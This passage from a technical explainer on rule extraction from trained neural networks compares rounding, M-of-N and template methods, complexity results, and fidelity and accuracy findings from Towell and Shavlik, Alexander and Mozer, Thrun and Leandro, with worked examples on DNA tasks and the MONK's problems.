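Weights in a trained network are rarely whole numbers, but we can multiply them by a constant and drop the remaining decimals. Shi and colleagues' example unit has weights of 1.15 on A, 0.95 on B and −1.05 on C, with a bias of −0.52. It computes "2 of {A, B, not C}". Multiplying everything by 100 gives whole numbers with W = 115 + 95 + 105 + 52 = 367. But weights of 1, 1 and −1 with a threshold of 1 compute the same rule, and then W is only 4. (Their units also fire when the sum is exactly zero. With whole-number weights, adding 0.5 to the bias converts their units to the convention used here.)

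Each extra digit of precision makes W about ten times larger. The amount of computation therefore grows polynomially with the magnitude of the numbers but exponentially with the number of digits.

Shi and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. Each image had 16 × 16 black or white pixels, so a single unit trained to tell 0 from 1 had 256 inputs. They trained ten such units from different starting weights. Average accuracy on test images was 97.8% with one digit of precision in the weights and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially as the precision increased, and at five digits all ten attempts to build one ran out of memory. Tests on all 45 pairs of digits followed a similar pattern.

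These figures measure the rounded units' accuracy, not their fidelity to the original units, and fidelity is what matters if the diagram is supposed to explain the original.

Marques-Silva and colleagues' experiments also show how much time and memory it can take to compile a classifier without rounding. They ran an existing program that tried to turn each of their 37 naive Bayes classifiers into a more general kind of diagram before listing explanations. It succeeded for only nine, and ran out of memory or exceeded the two-hour limit for the other 28. Their own algorithm needs no diagram and listed explanations 4 to 20 times faster, even excluding the other program's compilation time.

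### Rounding compared with clustering

Rounding and clustering both change the weights so that more input patterns have the same total. MofN uses the averages of clusters in a unit's own weights, so the new values suit that unit. Rounding moves every weight to the nearest or next value on an evenly spaced scale, whether or not the weights cluster around those values.

Rounding has an advantage when there are many different weights. Suppose a unit has 40 inputs, four with each whole-number weight from 1 to 10. Treating these as ten clusters of four gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations of counts. But the weights add up to 220, so a running total can take only 221 values, and a diagram needs at most 40 × 221 = 8,840 nodes. The diagram is smaller because combinations with the same total, such as one input with a weight of 6 and three with a weight of 2, can share a node.

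MofN tracks how many inputs in each cluster are on so that it can write a readable M-of-N rule, whereas no one can read a diagram with thousands of nodes. A diagram is more useful for answering questions about the unit by computer, such as whether it ever uses a particular input.

Rounding, like clustering, can change what the unit does. Dropping everything after the first decimal place changes each weight by less than 0.1, but with 256 inputs the total change could approach 25.6. Retraining the biases, as MofN does, could correct some of the resulting error.

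### Questions that remain hard

A description that makes one question easy can make another hard. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared single units with free binary decision diagrams, a class that includes the diagrams above:

| Question | From the unit's weights | From a decision diagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this set of conditions enough to explain the answer for an input? | polynomial | polynomial |
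| What is the shortest explanation for an input? | polynomial | NP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others make the unit fire? | #P-complete | polynomial |

(#P-complete problems are the hardest of a large class of counting problems, and computer scientists believe they are even harder than NP-complete ones.)

To judge a short rule by exactly how often it disagrees with its unit across all possible inputs, we have to count the inputs on which they differ. In general, we can't do this quickly from the weights alone. But if the weights are whole numbers of limited size, we can build the diagram and count from it.

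De Colnet and Marquis (2023) showed in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* that rules can also be listed from a still broader class of diagrams. Their algorithm finds any requested number of minimal rules in time polynomial in that number and the size of the diagram. Finding all the explanations for one input appears to be harder, because a method that did this in time polynomial in the diagram's size and the number of explanations would also have settled a question about hypergraphs that had long been open when they wrote. For a single unit, it is therefore better to take the explanations directly from the weights, as Marques-Silva and colleagues do.

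The best-known early result on the difficulty of rule extraction is in a 1996 workshop paper by Mostefa Golea. According to Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, Golea showed that extracting rules from trained networks is NP-hard in many cases, and so is extracting them directly from data. Learning rules from the examples instead of the network therefore doesn't avoid this difficulty in general. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that even checking finished rules against a whole network is co-NP-complete.

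## How accurate and readable were the extracted rules?

Checking rules exactly against a whole network is generally too hard, so researchers compare the two on a sample of cases. Towell and Shavlik did this on two molecular biology problems and also compared their rules with those of programs that don't use a network.

### Two DNA problems

One of the problems was the promoter task described earlier, with 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The promoters came from a published collection, and the other sequences from random positions in a stretch of virus DNA about 1,500 letters long that is thought to contain no promoters. Since 53 sequences of 57 letters total 3,021 letters, many of them must overlap, which makes the non-promoters less varied than 53 non-overlapping sequences would be.

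The other problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the surplus stretches of DNA that a cell cuts out when making a protein. Given 60 letters of DNA, a program must classify the midpoint as the start of a surplus stretch, the end of one, or neither. Towell and Shavlik drew 1,000 examples at random from a set of 3,190. Their 21 starting rules, taken from biology textbooks, classified 61% of the examples correctly, mainly by answering "neither". The rules recognised 40% of the ends and only 3% of the starts.

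MofN and SUBSET competed with three programs that produce rules without a network:

- C4.5 learns decision trees from the examples alone and converts them into rules.
- LINUS runs C4.5 with extra inputs, which record whether the conclusion of each starting rule holds.
- EITHER edits the starting rules until they fit the training examples.

Towell and Shavlik used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the examples into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. They took EITHER's results from its author's thesis, and have none for splice junctions because EITHER can't work with rules that contain "not".

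On promoters, MofN's rules made significantly fewer errors on new sequences than the rules of any other method, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the networks. The other four methods did about equally well. Alexander and Mozer put Towell and Shavlik's accuracy on this task at 93–96%. On splice junctions, MofN, C4.5, LINUS and the networks did not differ significantly, and SUBSET was much worse.

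MofN beat ordinary rule learning on only one of the two problems. That problem had just 106 examples, so classifying one more sequence correctly raises accuracy by almost a percentage point. Repeating the cross-validation averages out the effect of how the examples are split, but it reuses the same 106 sequences, so it provides little evidence about how the methods would compare on a new collection of promoters.

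Towell and Shavlik suggested two reasons for the result. Training can adjust a weight in small steps, whereas a program that edits rules has to add or remove a whole condition. Promoters may also suit M-of-N rules particularly well, because a promoter works if enough chemical bonds form at several possible sites. They acknowledged that this could limit how far the result generalises. Both of their problems involved DNA sequences, and both sets of starting rules were too strict, which KBANN corrects slightly better than other flaws.

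### Agreement with the network

To measure fidelity, Towell and Shavlik compared the answers of the rules and the networks on the training examples:

| Problem | Method | Agreement overall | When the network is right | When the network is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
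| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |

(The figures for MofN on promoters can't all be right, because the overall rate has to lie between the other two.)

The last column matters to anyone who hopes to find a network's mistakes by reading its rules. MofN's promoter rules reproduced only about one in ten of the network's errors. They corrected the rest, because a sequence either is or isn't a promoter, so rules that disagree with a wrong network must be right. That is good for classifying DNA, but readers would learn very little from the rules about where the network fails.

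The rules inherited some of the network's weaknesses. They were wrong on 10% of the sequences that the network got wrong, but on only 2% of those it got right.

These results rest on few errors because the networks fitted their training examples well. The splice-junction figures for MofN imply that the network misclassified about 3% of the examples, or roughly 30 of the 900 in each training set. Networks usually make more mistakes on new cases, so fidelity is probably lower on those cases. If the promoter rates carried over to new sequences and the network misclassified 5% of them, the rules would agree with the network on about 94% of the sequences.

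### Reading the rules

SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents for splice junctions. Both sets are longer than most people would read. Towell and Shavlik also printed a shortened promoter set with fewer than 40 rules, but it was wrong about a quarter of the time.

MofN produced fewer rules than the starting sets contained, with about the same total number of antecedents. This count favors MofN slightly because Towell and Shavlik counted the rules before the final simplification step, which can increase their number. SUBSET's individual rules were slightly shorter than MofN's and had fewer negated conditions, so MofN's advantage is that its whole rule set is smaller.

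For promoters, MofN returned four rules for "minus 10" and four for "minus 35", besides the top rule that requires both. Five of these eight are weighted sums. One of them concerns six neighbouring positions and favours the letters TATGAT:

minus 10 if 10 < 3.0 × (number of matches at positions 1, 2, 3 and 6) + 1.8 × (number of matches at positions 4 and 5)

Four matches at the heavier positions give 12, and three heavier matches plus one lighter match give 10.8. Both totals are enough, but two heavier and two lighter matches give only 9.6. The rule is therefore satisfied by all four of the heavier letters, or by three of them and at least one of the lighter ones. One of the starting rules for this site had required all six letters of TATAAT. Towell and Shavlik saw a general pattern in which the extracted rules tolerate some mismatches, which the starting rules did not allow.

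A rule without weights can take just as much work to understand. Another of the "minus 10" rules looks at three positions and has two parts:

- at least 2 of {C at the first, A at the second, T at the third}
- not even 1 of {A or G at the first, C, G or T at the second, C or G at the third}

The second part allows only C or T at the first position, A at the second, and A or T at the third. The first part then requires one more match, which leaves C-A-T, C-A-A and T-A-T. A list of these three patterns would have been easier to read than the M-of-N rule.

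Towell and Shavlik were not completely satisfied with the promoter rules, which they called "somewhat murky", though far clearer than a network of 3,000 links. They pointed out that biologists already describe DNA sites with tables of letter weights, so biologists would at least find the weighted rules familiar.

The most useful thing about these rules may be how little they use the "conformation" condition. MofN, SUBSET and EITHER all dropped it, and LINUS seldom used it, which suggests that the condition contributes little to telling these promoters from other sequences and that its absence is not a quirk of extraction.

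Nobody outside the project had to use the rules in these tests. The three-position rule is simple by antecedent count, with only six, but most readers would need pencil and paper to work out what it allows.

### Why rules can beat their network

In the early experiments behind *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, MofN's rules classified new cases better than the networks they were extracted from on both DNA problems, by a statistically significant margin. This seems odd, because the rules are a simplified copy of the network.

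Towell and Shavlik's explanation was overfitting, which happens when a network learns accidental features of its training examples that don't hold for new cases. MofN deletes most of a network's connections, especially those with small weights, which may remove many of these features. Researchers had seen similar gains in accuracy from pruning networks.

Two observations suggest that the rules were more accurate than the networks because extraction reduced overfitting. When Towell and Shavlik changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks improved but the rules hardly changed, so the rules were no longer significantly more accurate. The gap between training and test accuracy was also smaller for the rules than for the networks, as we would expect if extraction gives up some of the fit to the training data.

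The best evidence comes from the MONK's problems, where the correct rule is known and there are only 432 possible cases, so a test can cover all of them. Towell and Shavlik damaged the correct rules, for instance by adding, deleting or swapping antecedents, and built KBANN networks from the damaged versions. They trained each network on a small sample of the cases and extracted rules with MofN and SUBSET. They then enlarged the sample until the network and both sets of rules classified all 432 cases correctly, and recorded how many examples each needed.

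In all but one of the plotted versions of the problems, MofN's rules needed fewer examples than the network. Whenever the rules were already perfect and the network was not, the network had fitted every training example, and its remaining errors came from the combined effect of many small weights. SUBSET, which isn't designed to remove these weights, usually needed more examples than the network. For one version of the first problem, it never produced correct rules, even though the network reliably learned the task from half of the cases.

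MofN also recovered the original rules for four of the five damaged versions of the first problem, and added a few useless antecedents in the fifth. But extraction could not make up for a network's failure to learn. In seven of the 15 versions of the second problem, the network could not fit even its training examples, and both methods rarely, if ever, found the correct rules.

These experiments are convincing evidence that extraction can act as pruning, but they used problems that suit pruning. The correct answer to each problem is a short rule, so deleting small weights brings the network closer to that rule. If a task depended on many weak influences, deleting them would make the rules worse than the network.

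Extracted rules can be more accurate than their network only if they misdescribe it somewhere, a conflict Zhou named the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Rules with perfect fidelity would reproduce the network's errors and so have exactly its accuracy. Zhou cites six studies, including Towell and Shavlik's, in which extracted rules generalised better than the network.

He therefore argues that researchers should judge rules by only one of the two measures, depending on their goal, and that those who want to understand the network should see it as a bad sign if the rules outperform it. By this standard, Towell and Shavlik's results are stronger evidence that MofN can refine a biologist's rules than that it can explain a network.

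### Template matching

Alexander and Mozer first trained networks on every possible input for four small logic problems, including two versions of XOR. The extracted rules gave the correct output for every pattern, and the average extraction error never exceeded 2.2%.

They then used the MONK's problems, with the standard training sets of 122 to 169 examples. On the first two problems, both the networks and the rules classified all 432 cases correctly. In the original comparison of learning programs, only nine of 23 did this on the first problem and four of 25 on the second. On the third problem, whose training set contains deliberate errors, the network and the rules both scored 97.2%.

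Alexander and Mozer also tried three sets of real data: the promoters, the voting records of members of the US House of Representatives, and the breast tumours described earlier. The task with the voting records was to predict a member's party from 16 votes. Averaged over ten sets of starting weights, the results were:

| Task | Network, training | Rules, training | Network, test | Rules, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
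| Promoters | 100.0% | 95.9% | 94.2% | 87.6% |
| Voting records | 97.3% | 96.2% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Breast tumours | 98.5% | 96.3% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

On promoters, the single 5-of-13 rule made more than twice as many errors as the network, about 13 in 106 sequences compared with 6.

On the other two tasks, the rules lost almost no accuracy and are easy to follow. The most common voting rule identifies someone as a Democrat if they took either one particular position on a bill to freeze physicians' fees or the listed positions on at least five of six other bills. A typical set of tumour rules classifies a tumour as malignant if it meets at least four of eight conditions, such as "thickness above 3", and at least three of six others.

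Alexander and Mozer concluded from the nearly equal scores that the rules capture a significant part of what these networks compute. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the network and the rules could be wrong on different cases. On the voting records, the network was wrong on 4.3% of the test cases and the rules on 4.1%. The two disagreed on 8.4% of the cases if their errors never overlapped, and on only 0.2% if their errors overlapped as much as possible. Fidelity, the share of cases on which they agree, could therefore be anywhere from 91.6% to 99.8%. On promoters, the same calculation gives a range from 81.8% to 93.4%.

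The networks were also unusually easy to extract rules from. Those for promoters and voting records had no hidden units, so each was a single output unit whose inputs were exactly on or off. The Boolean-unit assumption therefore could not cause errors, and there were no rules from different units to join. Only the tumour network, which had three hidden units with positive incoming weights, tested the method on either point. After extracting the rules for the hidden units, Alexander and Mozer briefly retrained the output unit before extracting its rule.

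Towell and Shavlik's networks had a different advantage, since they were built from rules. Thrun's objection to special training and architectures therefore applies to most of the good results from these years.

### Later comparisons

Craven and Shavlik partly answered this objection in 1993. The rules they extracted from ordinary networks classified new cases better than the rules C4.5 learned, although they trained the networks with soft weight-sharing, which is itself a special method.

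Setiono and Liu's *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* found that the extracted rules were comparable to decision trees in accuracy, number and length. Setiono's *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting* (1997) reported reasonably compact rules with high accuracy on molecular biology data. Its method replaces any hidden unit that still has too many inputs after pruning with a small, newly trained network. His *Extracting M-of-N rules from trained neural networks* (2000) constrains the network itself, which takes only −1/+1 inputs and passes each connection into a hidden unit through a squashing function. Zhou counts this among the six studies in which the rules beat the network.

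Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, paid more attention to fidelity. They proved that their method is sound, and their experiments on textbook examples and real-world problems showed that very high fidelity is possible. They also proved that the method is complete, meaning it misses no rules, for a class of networks they call regular. Other networks have to be divided into regular parts first, and for those networks they proved only soundness.

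Each of these studies introduced its own method rather than replicating the founding experiments. Their testing was also uneven. According to *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, researchers who extracted rules from single networks very rarely used tenfold cross-validation, so Towell and Shavlik's use of it in 1993 was an exception. The study ran ten rounds of it on each of 25 two-class problems, but it compared groups of networks, groups of small decision trees and support vector machines (another kind of classifier), so it doesn't show whether SUBSET, MofN or template matching would perform best on the same networks.

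## What happens when units are not simply on or off?

A correct rule for a hidden unit can still lead to a wrong answer when the next unit's rule uses it. The rule records only whether the hidden unit is on, but the next unit receives its exact activation.

Suppose that a hidden unit, H, has two inputs, A and B, each with a weight of 2, and a bias of −1.6. Either input alone brings the sum to +0.4, so the rule is "H if at least 1 of {A, B}". An output unit, O, receives only H, with a weight of 10 and a bias of −7. Its sum is +3 when H is fully on, so its rule is "O if H". Together the rules give "O if A or B", but with logistic units the network does something else:

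| Inputs on | Sum at H | Activation of H | Sum at O | Activation of O | Answer of the joined rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | −1.6 | 0.17 | −5.3 | 0.005 | off |
| one | +0.4 | 0.60 | −1.0 | 0.27 | on |
| both | +2.4 | 0.92 | +2.2 | 0.90 | on |

The network computes "A and B". One active input is enough for H to count as on, but H then sends only 60% of its full signal, and O needs 70%.

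We could repair the rules by counting H as on only above 0.7, which takes a sum of about 0.85. But suppose a second output unit, P, also receives H with a weight of 10 and has a bias of −5. P fires whenever H exceeds 0.5, so it computes "A or B", and no single cut-off for H is right for both output units.

Units that count as off can cause errors too. A unit with a weight of 6 on each of three hidden units and a bias of −5 should stay off when all three are off. But if each has an activation of 0.4, they contribute a total of 7.2 and the unit fires.

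### How close to 0 or 1 is close enough?

If every hidden activation is within ε of 0 or 1, rounding the activations changes the next unit's sum by at most ε times the total magnitude of its weights. The unit's rule stays correct if that change is less than the distance between zero and the nearest sum that on-off inputs can produce.

The two-out-of-three unit from earlier has three weights of 10 and a bias of −15, so its sums are never closer to zero than 5. Its weights total 30 in magnitude, so ε can be just under 5/30, or 0.17. A hidden unit's output is that close to 0 or 1 when its own sum is more than about 1.6 from zero. With 30 hidden inputs instead of three, and the same weights and gap, ε must be below 0.017, so the hidden sums must be more than about 4.1 from zero. These are worst-case limits, but they show why hidden units in wider layers need outputs closer to 0 or 1.

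Ordinary training does not enforce any such limit. Towell and Shavlik stopped training once every output was within 0.20 of its target, unless another stopping rule ended it sooner. An output unit could therefore finish at 0.8, with a sum of only 1.4, and the criterion did not constrain the hidden units.

### Training units towards the extremes

Alexander and Mozer added a penalty for intermediate activations to the error that training reduces. For units that run from −1 to +1, for example, a penalty of 1 − a² on each hidden activation a is zero at either end of the range and largest when a = 0.

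The penalty made a large difference on the negation problem. In Rumelhart and colleagues' version of this problem, three outputs copy three of the four inputs, or reverse them if the fourth input is on. When Alexander and Mozer trained a network without the penalty, one set of extracted rules was right for only 8 of the 16 input patterns. With the penalty, the rules were right for all 16. Rules that ignored the fourth input would also get 8 patterns right in Rumelhart and colleagues' version, so a score of 8 could mean that the rules had missed the negation entirely.

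Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, also mattered. Without it, Alexander and Mozer's networks learned the first two MONK's problems, but the weights did not yield readable rules. One likely reason is that, as described earlier for grouped inputs, very different sets of weights can make a unit fire in the same cases, and some of these sets look nothing like a template. Weight decay favours sets with smaller weights.

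Weight decay also shrinks the weights that matter. If a unit's sums are ±5 and weight decay halves its weights and bias, its activations move from 0.993 and 0.007 to 0.924 and 0.076. Weight decay alone can therefore make the weights easier to read but the units less clearly on or off. The penalty on intermediate activations works against this side effect.

Towell and Shavlik used very gentle weight decay, multiplying each weight by 0.99999 after every example, so the effect depends on the amount of training. After 500 passes through the training set, a weight that training never reinforced would keep 62% of its size with about 95 promoter examples, but only about 1% with 900 splice-junction examples.

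### Concepts that involve many units

The problem so far has been that a unit has the right meaning but its activation is not close enough to fully on or off. A deeper objection is that single units may not stand for single concepts. A network can represent one concept by a pattern across many units, and each of those units can help represent many other concepts.

In Rumelhart and colleagues' encoder problem, for example, a network has eight inputs, only one of which is on at a time, and must reproduce the same pattern at eight outputs after passing it through three hidden units. Three on-off units have eight combinations, one for each pattern, so each hidden unit is on for four of the eight patterns, and we need all three to identify any one pattern. A rule such as "H1 if input 2, 3, 5 or 8 is on" can be correct without matching any concept a reader would recognise.

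This kind of sharing does not make the joined rules wrong. If the hidden units are on-off, substituting their rules into the output rules still gives the right answers, although the intermediate steps tell the reader little. Intermediate activations are more damaging. In the trained encoder that Rumelhart and colleagues reported, four of the eight patterns had a hidden unit at 0.5:

| Pattern | Hidden activations | If 0.5 counts as off | If 0.5 counts as on |
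| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 6 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 7 | 1, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 8 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

If 0.5 counts as off, patterns 1 and 8 become identical, and if it counts as on, patterns 6 and 7 do. Counting it as on for one unit and off for the other makes a different pair identical. So on-off rules would fail to separate two patterns that the network distinguishes. The network could have used an on-off code, but training did not find one here.

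Thrun (1994), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, responded to this objection by testing rules against the whole network. His method, validity interval analysis, gives each unit a range of possible activations and narrows these ranges by passing them forwards and backwards through the network. To prove a rule, Thrun assumes that the rule is false and looks for a contradiction.

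We can use it to prove "if B is off, O is off" for the network with H and O. We assume the opposite, that B is off and O is on. A can have any value from 0 to 1, so H's sum is between −1.6 and +0.4 and its activation is between 0.17 and 0.60. But O can be on only if H's activation exceeds 0.70. H cannot meet both conditions, so the rule holds, even for intermediate values of A. The method ignores some of the dependencies between units' activations, so it can fail to confirm a true rule, but it never confirms a false one.

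Thrun tested the method on a robot arm, a task with real-valued inputs. But the method does not explain the individual units, since a proof of this kind does not require H to stand for anything.

A less drastic answer is to give units more than two levels. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe decompositional methods as assuming that activations are discrete after training, which allows more than two levels. Setiono and Liu, for instance, grouped each hidden unit's activations into a few levels and wrote rules for those levels. In the example, H has three levels, and the rule "O if H is at its highest level" is correct. Three levels would also distinguish all eight encoder patterns. But the search grows from 1,024 combinations to 59,049 when ten hidden inputs have three levels each instead of two. The levels also come from the training examples, so an unfamiliar input may produce an activation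 that falls between them.

### Explaining a network or replacing it

Researchers who wanted to keep reading single units mostly tried to produce networks that suit the method. KBANN does this by starting from written rules, so every hidden unit has a name. Towell and Shavlik acknowledged 1986 work by Richard Sutton suggesting that units do not always keep their meanings during training. They proposed that a program should at least flag rules from units that had changed a lot, so a person could review them. Adding hidden units would let the network learn a missing concept without distorting the existing ones, but the new units would have no names, which brings back the original problem.

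Pruning, as in Setiono's method, removes connections before extraction, so rules need fewer conditions and leave out fewer small signals. Sparsity penalties have a similar effect during training, because they push weights to zero unless keeping them substantially reduces the error on the training examples.

Another approach is to make the activation function steeper, which Towell and Shavlik did by multiplying each sum by 5 or more. With one input on, H's multiplied sum is 2.0 and its activation rises from 0.60 to 0.88. O's sum before multiplication is then +1.8, so O fires. The steeper network computes "A or B", which matches the unchanged rules only because the network now gives a different answer.

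Whether rules obtained in this way explain a network depends on which network people use. If designers train a network with the penalties or the steeper activation and then use that network, the rules describe the system that makes the decisions, though the constraints may reduce its accuracy. If someone changes an existing network to read it, the rules describe a substitute, and the only way to tell how good a substitute it is is to compare its answers with the original's.

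MofN does the second, because it alters the network after the original training has finished. Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity against the original networks, so their figures include any damage from these alterations. The extracted rules closely matched the original networks on both DNA problems, but those networks had been initialized from rules.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues call a method constrained if it needs a modified network or special training. Most of these remedies are constrained in this sense, which was Thrun's objection to them. They do not help much with an arbitrary network already in use. Interval analysis and additional activation levels are better suited to explaining an existing network, because they can leave its activations as they are.

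### Units that compute many-valued logic

If designers are going to build a readable network anyway, they can choose units whose intermediate activations have a logical meaning. Leandro (2016), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction using Łukasiewicz Logics*, a paper first published in 2009, did this with a logic in which statements can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Its basic operations are:

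- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, these operations match the ordinary "not", "and" and "or". All three are piecewise linear, so a unit can compute them exactly if it uses a clipped linear function instead of the S-shaped logistic function. Such a unit outputs its sum unchanged if the sum is between 0 and 1, 0 if it is lower, and 1 if it is higher.

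Leandro built on a result by Castro and Trillas to show when a unit with several inputs is a single connective. Suppose that all its nonzero weights are 1 or −1, with p positive weights and n negative ones. Then:

- if the bias is 1 − p, the unit is an AND of the positively weighted inputs and the negations of the others
- if the bias is n, the unit is an OR of the same conditions

Each negated input x contributes 1 − x, so the truth values of all the conditions add up to the weighted sum of the inputs plus n. An OR is this total clipped at 1, so its bias is n. An AND of m = n + p conditions is this total minus m − 1, so its bias is n − (n + p − 1) = 1 − p.

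For 0/1 inputs, this is the rule for whole-number units described earlier. It now also holds for every value in between, so a half-on hidden unit no longer makes the next rule wrong. Suppose that H is "x or y" and O is "H and z", with x = 0.2, y = 0.3 and z = 0.9. H has an activation of 0.5 and O has one of 0.4. Evaluating "(x or y) and z" directly also gives 0.4.

These connectives differ slightly from the everyday ones. In ordinary logic, "A and A" means the same as "A", but here, if A is 0.6, "A and A" is 0.2. Joining two half-true conditions with "and" gives a completely false one. A reader who takes "and" in the usual way can therefore misread a formula even when it matches its network exactly.

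Some units with whole-number weights also fail the bias conditions. Leandro's example has weights of −1, 1 and 1 and a bias of 0. With 0/1 inputs it computes "2 of {not x₁, x₂, x₃}", one of the simplest M-of-N rules. Splitting it into two-input units gives three different formulas:

- x₃ or (not x₁ and x₂)
- not x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)
- x₃ and (not x₁ or x₂)

Each is wrong for one of the eight on-off patterns. An exact formula exists, because McNaughton's theorem guarantees one for any clipped sum with whole-number weights and bias. But that formula has to use some inputs more than once, and Leandro's splitting procedure uses each input only once. For this unit, a template would have given a shorter and more accurate description.

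### Driving the weights to whole numbers

Training normally produces fractional weights, so the method has to move them to −1, 0 or 1 without losing what the network has learned. In a September 2026 extension, Leandro compared three ways to do this.

**Levenberg–Marquardt training** estimates the curvature of the error to take larger steps in better directions than ordinary backpropagation. In the 2009 version, a smoothing function moved the weights towards whole numbers after each step. For a positive weight w below 1, this function is sinⁿ(πw/2). With n = 2, it moves 0.8 to 0.90 and 0.3 to 0.21, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The new version corrects a mistake in the step size, which had produced steps of length 47 when the weights had a length of about 0.1. It also adds skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output.

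Near the end of training, Leandro raises n from 2 to 16. The formula pushes every weight below 1 towards zero, although he describes large values of n as approaching ordinary rounding. Applying it once each with n = 2, 4, 8 and 16 reduces a weight of 0.7 to 0.14, even though 0.7 rounds to 1.

**Straight-through estimation** stores fractional weights but rounds them whenever the network calculates an answer. Weights above 1/3 count as 1, those below −1/3 count as −1, and the rest count as 0. Training then adjusts the stored weights as if the rounding had not happened. The final weights are therefore whole numbers.

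**Proximal regularisation** trains the network normally for the first 65% of training, then phases in two penalties. One is proportional to the size of each weight and favours zeros. The other is w²(1 − w²), which is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and peaks between them at about ±0.71. A final rounding step again guarantees whole-number weights.

### Results on six data sets

Leandro ran each method ten times on each data set. The table gives average test accuracy and, for Levenberg–Marquardt, the number of runs that reached whole-number weights:

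| Data set | Levenberg–Marquardt | Straight-through | Proximal | Whole-number runs, Levenberg–Marquardt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mushrooms | 66.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 6 of 10 |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 9 of 10 |
| MONK's 1 | 56.5% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK's 2 | 63.1% | 70.4% | 67.1% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK's 3 | 71.4% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% | 57.2% | 63.2% | 0 of 10 |

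(The Levenberg–Marquardt figure for breast cancer comes from networks with fractional weights, so there is no formula behind it.)

These results are poor. On every data set except the first MONK's problem, the proximal networks collapsed to a single answer for every case, so their scores are no better than we could get by ignoring the inputs. Levenberg–Marquardt did worse than this baseline on heart disease and the second MONK's problem, and only slightly better on mushrooms. By comparison, Alexander and Mozer's rules classified every case correctly on the first two MONK's problems.

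The skip connections helped the weights settle at whole numbers. Without them, the weights did so in none of the ten heart disease runs. But whole-number weights are useful only if the resulting formula is right, and correct formulas were uncommon even in tests where the formula was known. Levenberg–Marquardt recovered one simple formula exactly in one run out of ten and another in five out of ten.

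The 2009 paper reported much better results on mushrooms. One formula, an OR of two conjunctions with three conditions each, was 98.9% accurate. But Leandro first selected the relevant inputs and kept training new networks until one performed well enough. He also treated the data set as a truth table to reproduce, whereas the 2026 figures are averages on separate test cases. Even then, units that were neither ANDs nor ORs became more common as he demanded higher accuracy. One network classified every mushroom correctly, but three of its units could not be read exactly, and the formula that approximated them was wrong for 40 cases.

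Individual runs in the 2026 paper also look better than the averages. A proximal network for heart disease used five of 22 inputs and reached 85.0% accuracy, identifying 21 of the 24 patients with the disease. It can't be one of the ten runs in the table, because those all scored 60.0%. Its formula classifies a patient as having the disease if two sets of reassuring signs are both absent. A patient for whom each set is half present scores 0 (healthy), rather than the 0.5 a reader might expect, because of the unusual "and".

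The paper's most prominent result is a formula for the third MONK's problem with 97.2% accuracy. It came from a single run, while the average over all ten was 71.4%. Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% to the errors that the problem's creators deliberately added to the labels. According to the description of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts data sets and models, those errors are only in the training set. The correct rule has two parts, either of which is enough:

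- the jacket is not blue and the body is not octagonal
- the jacket is green and the figure is holding a sword

The first part of the rule covers 216 of the 432 possible cases. The second covers 36, but 24 of these already satisfy the first. A formula with only the first part is therefore wrong for 12 cases, those with an octagonal body, a green jacket and a sword, so its accuracy is 420/432, or 97.2%. Leandro's formula, "not (body shape or jacket colour)", has the form of the first part alone, so the missing 2.8% comes from the second part, which the network did not learn.

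## How are the rules of separate units combined?

A rule for an output unit is usually written in terms of hidden units, so it doesn't yet link inputs to outputs. To link them, we can either keep a hierarchy, in which each hidden unit is an intermediate term with its own definition, or replace each hidden unit with its rules until only inputs remain. Substitution took one line for the XOR networks. In larger networks, it can make a description much shorter or much longer.

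### A case where substitution helps

The MONK's problems describe 432 imaginary figures by six attributes. In the first problem, a figure belongs to the target class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. There are three shapes (round, square and octagonal) and four jacket colours. Alexander and Mozer's network for this problem had three hidden units. A network of that shape can solve the problem using only 2-of-3 rules, for example:

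- H1 if 2 of {head not round, body not round, jacket red}
- H2 if 2 of {head not square, body not square, jacket red}
- H3 if 2 of {head not octagonal, body not octagonal, jacket red}
- in the class if 2 of {H1, H2, H3}

It isn't obvious that these rules are right. But the hidden rules differ only in the shape they mention, so four cases are enough to check them:

| Jacket | Head | Body | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
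| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red | round | round | off | on | on | on |
| red | round | square | on | on | on | on |
| not red | round | round | off | on | on | on |
| not red | round | square | off | off | on | off |

The output is off only when the shapes differ and the jacket is not red, as it should be.

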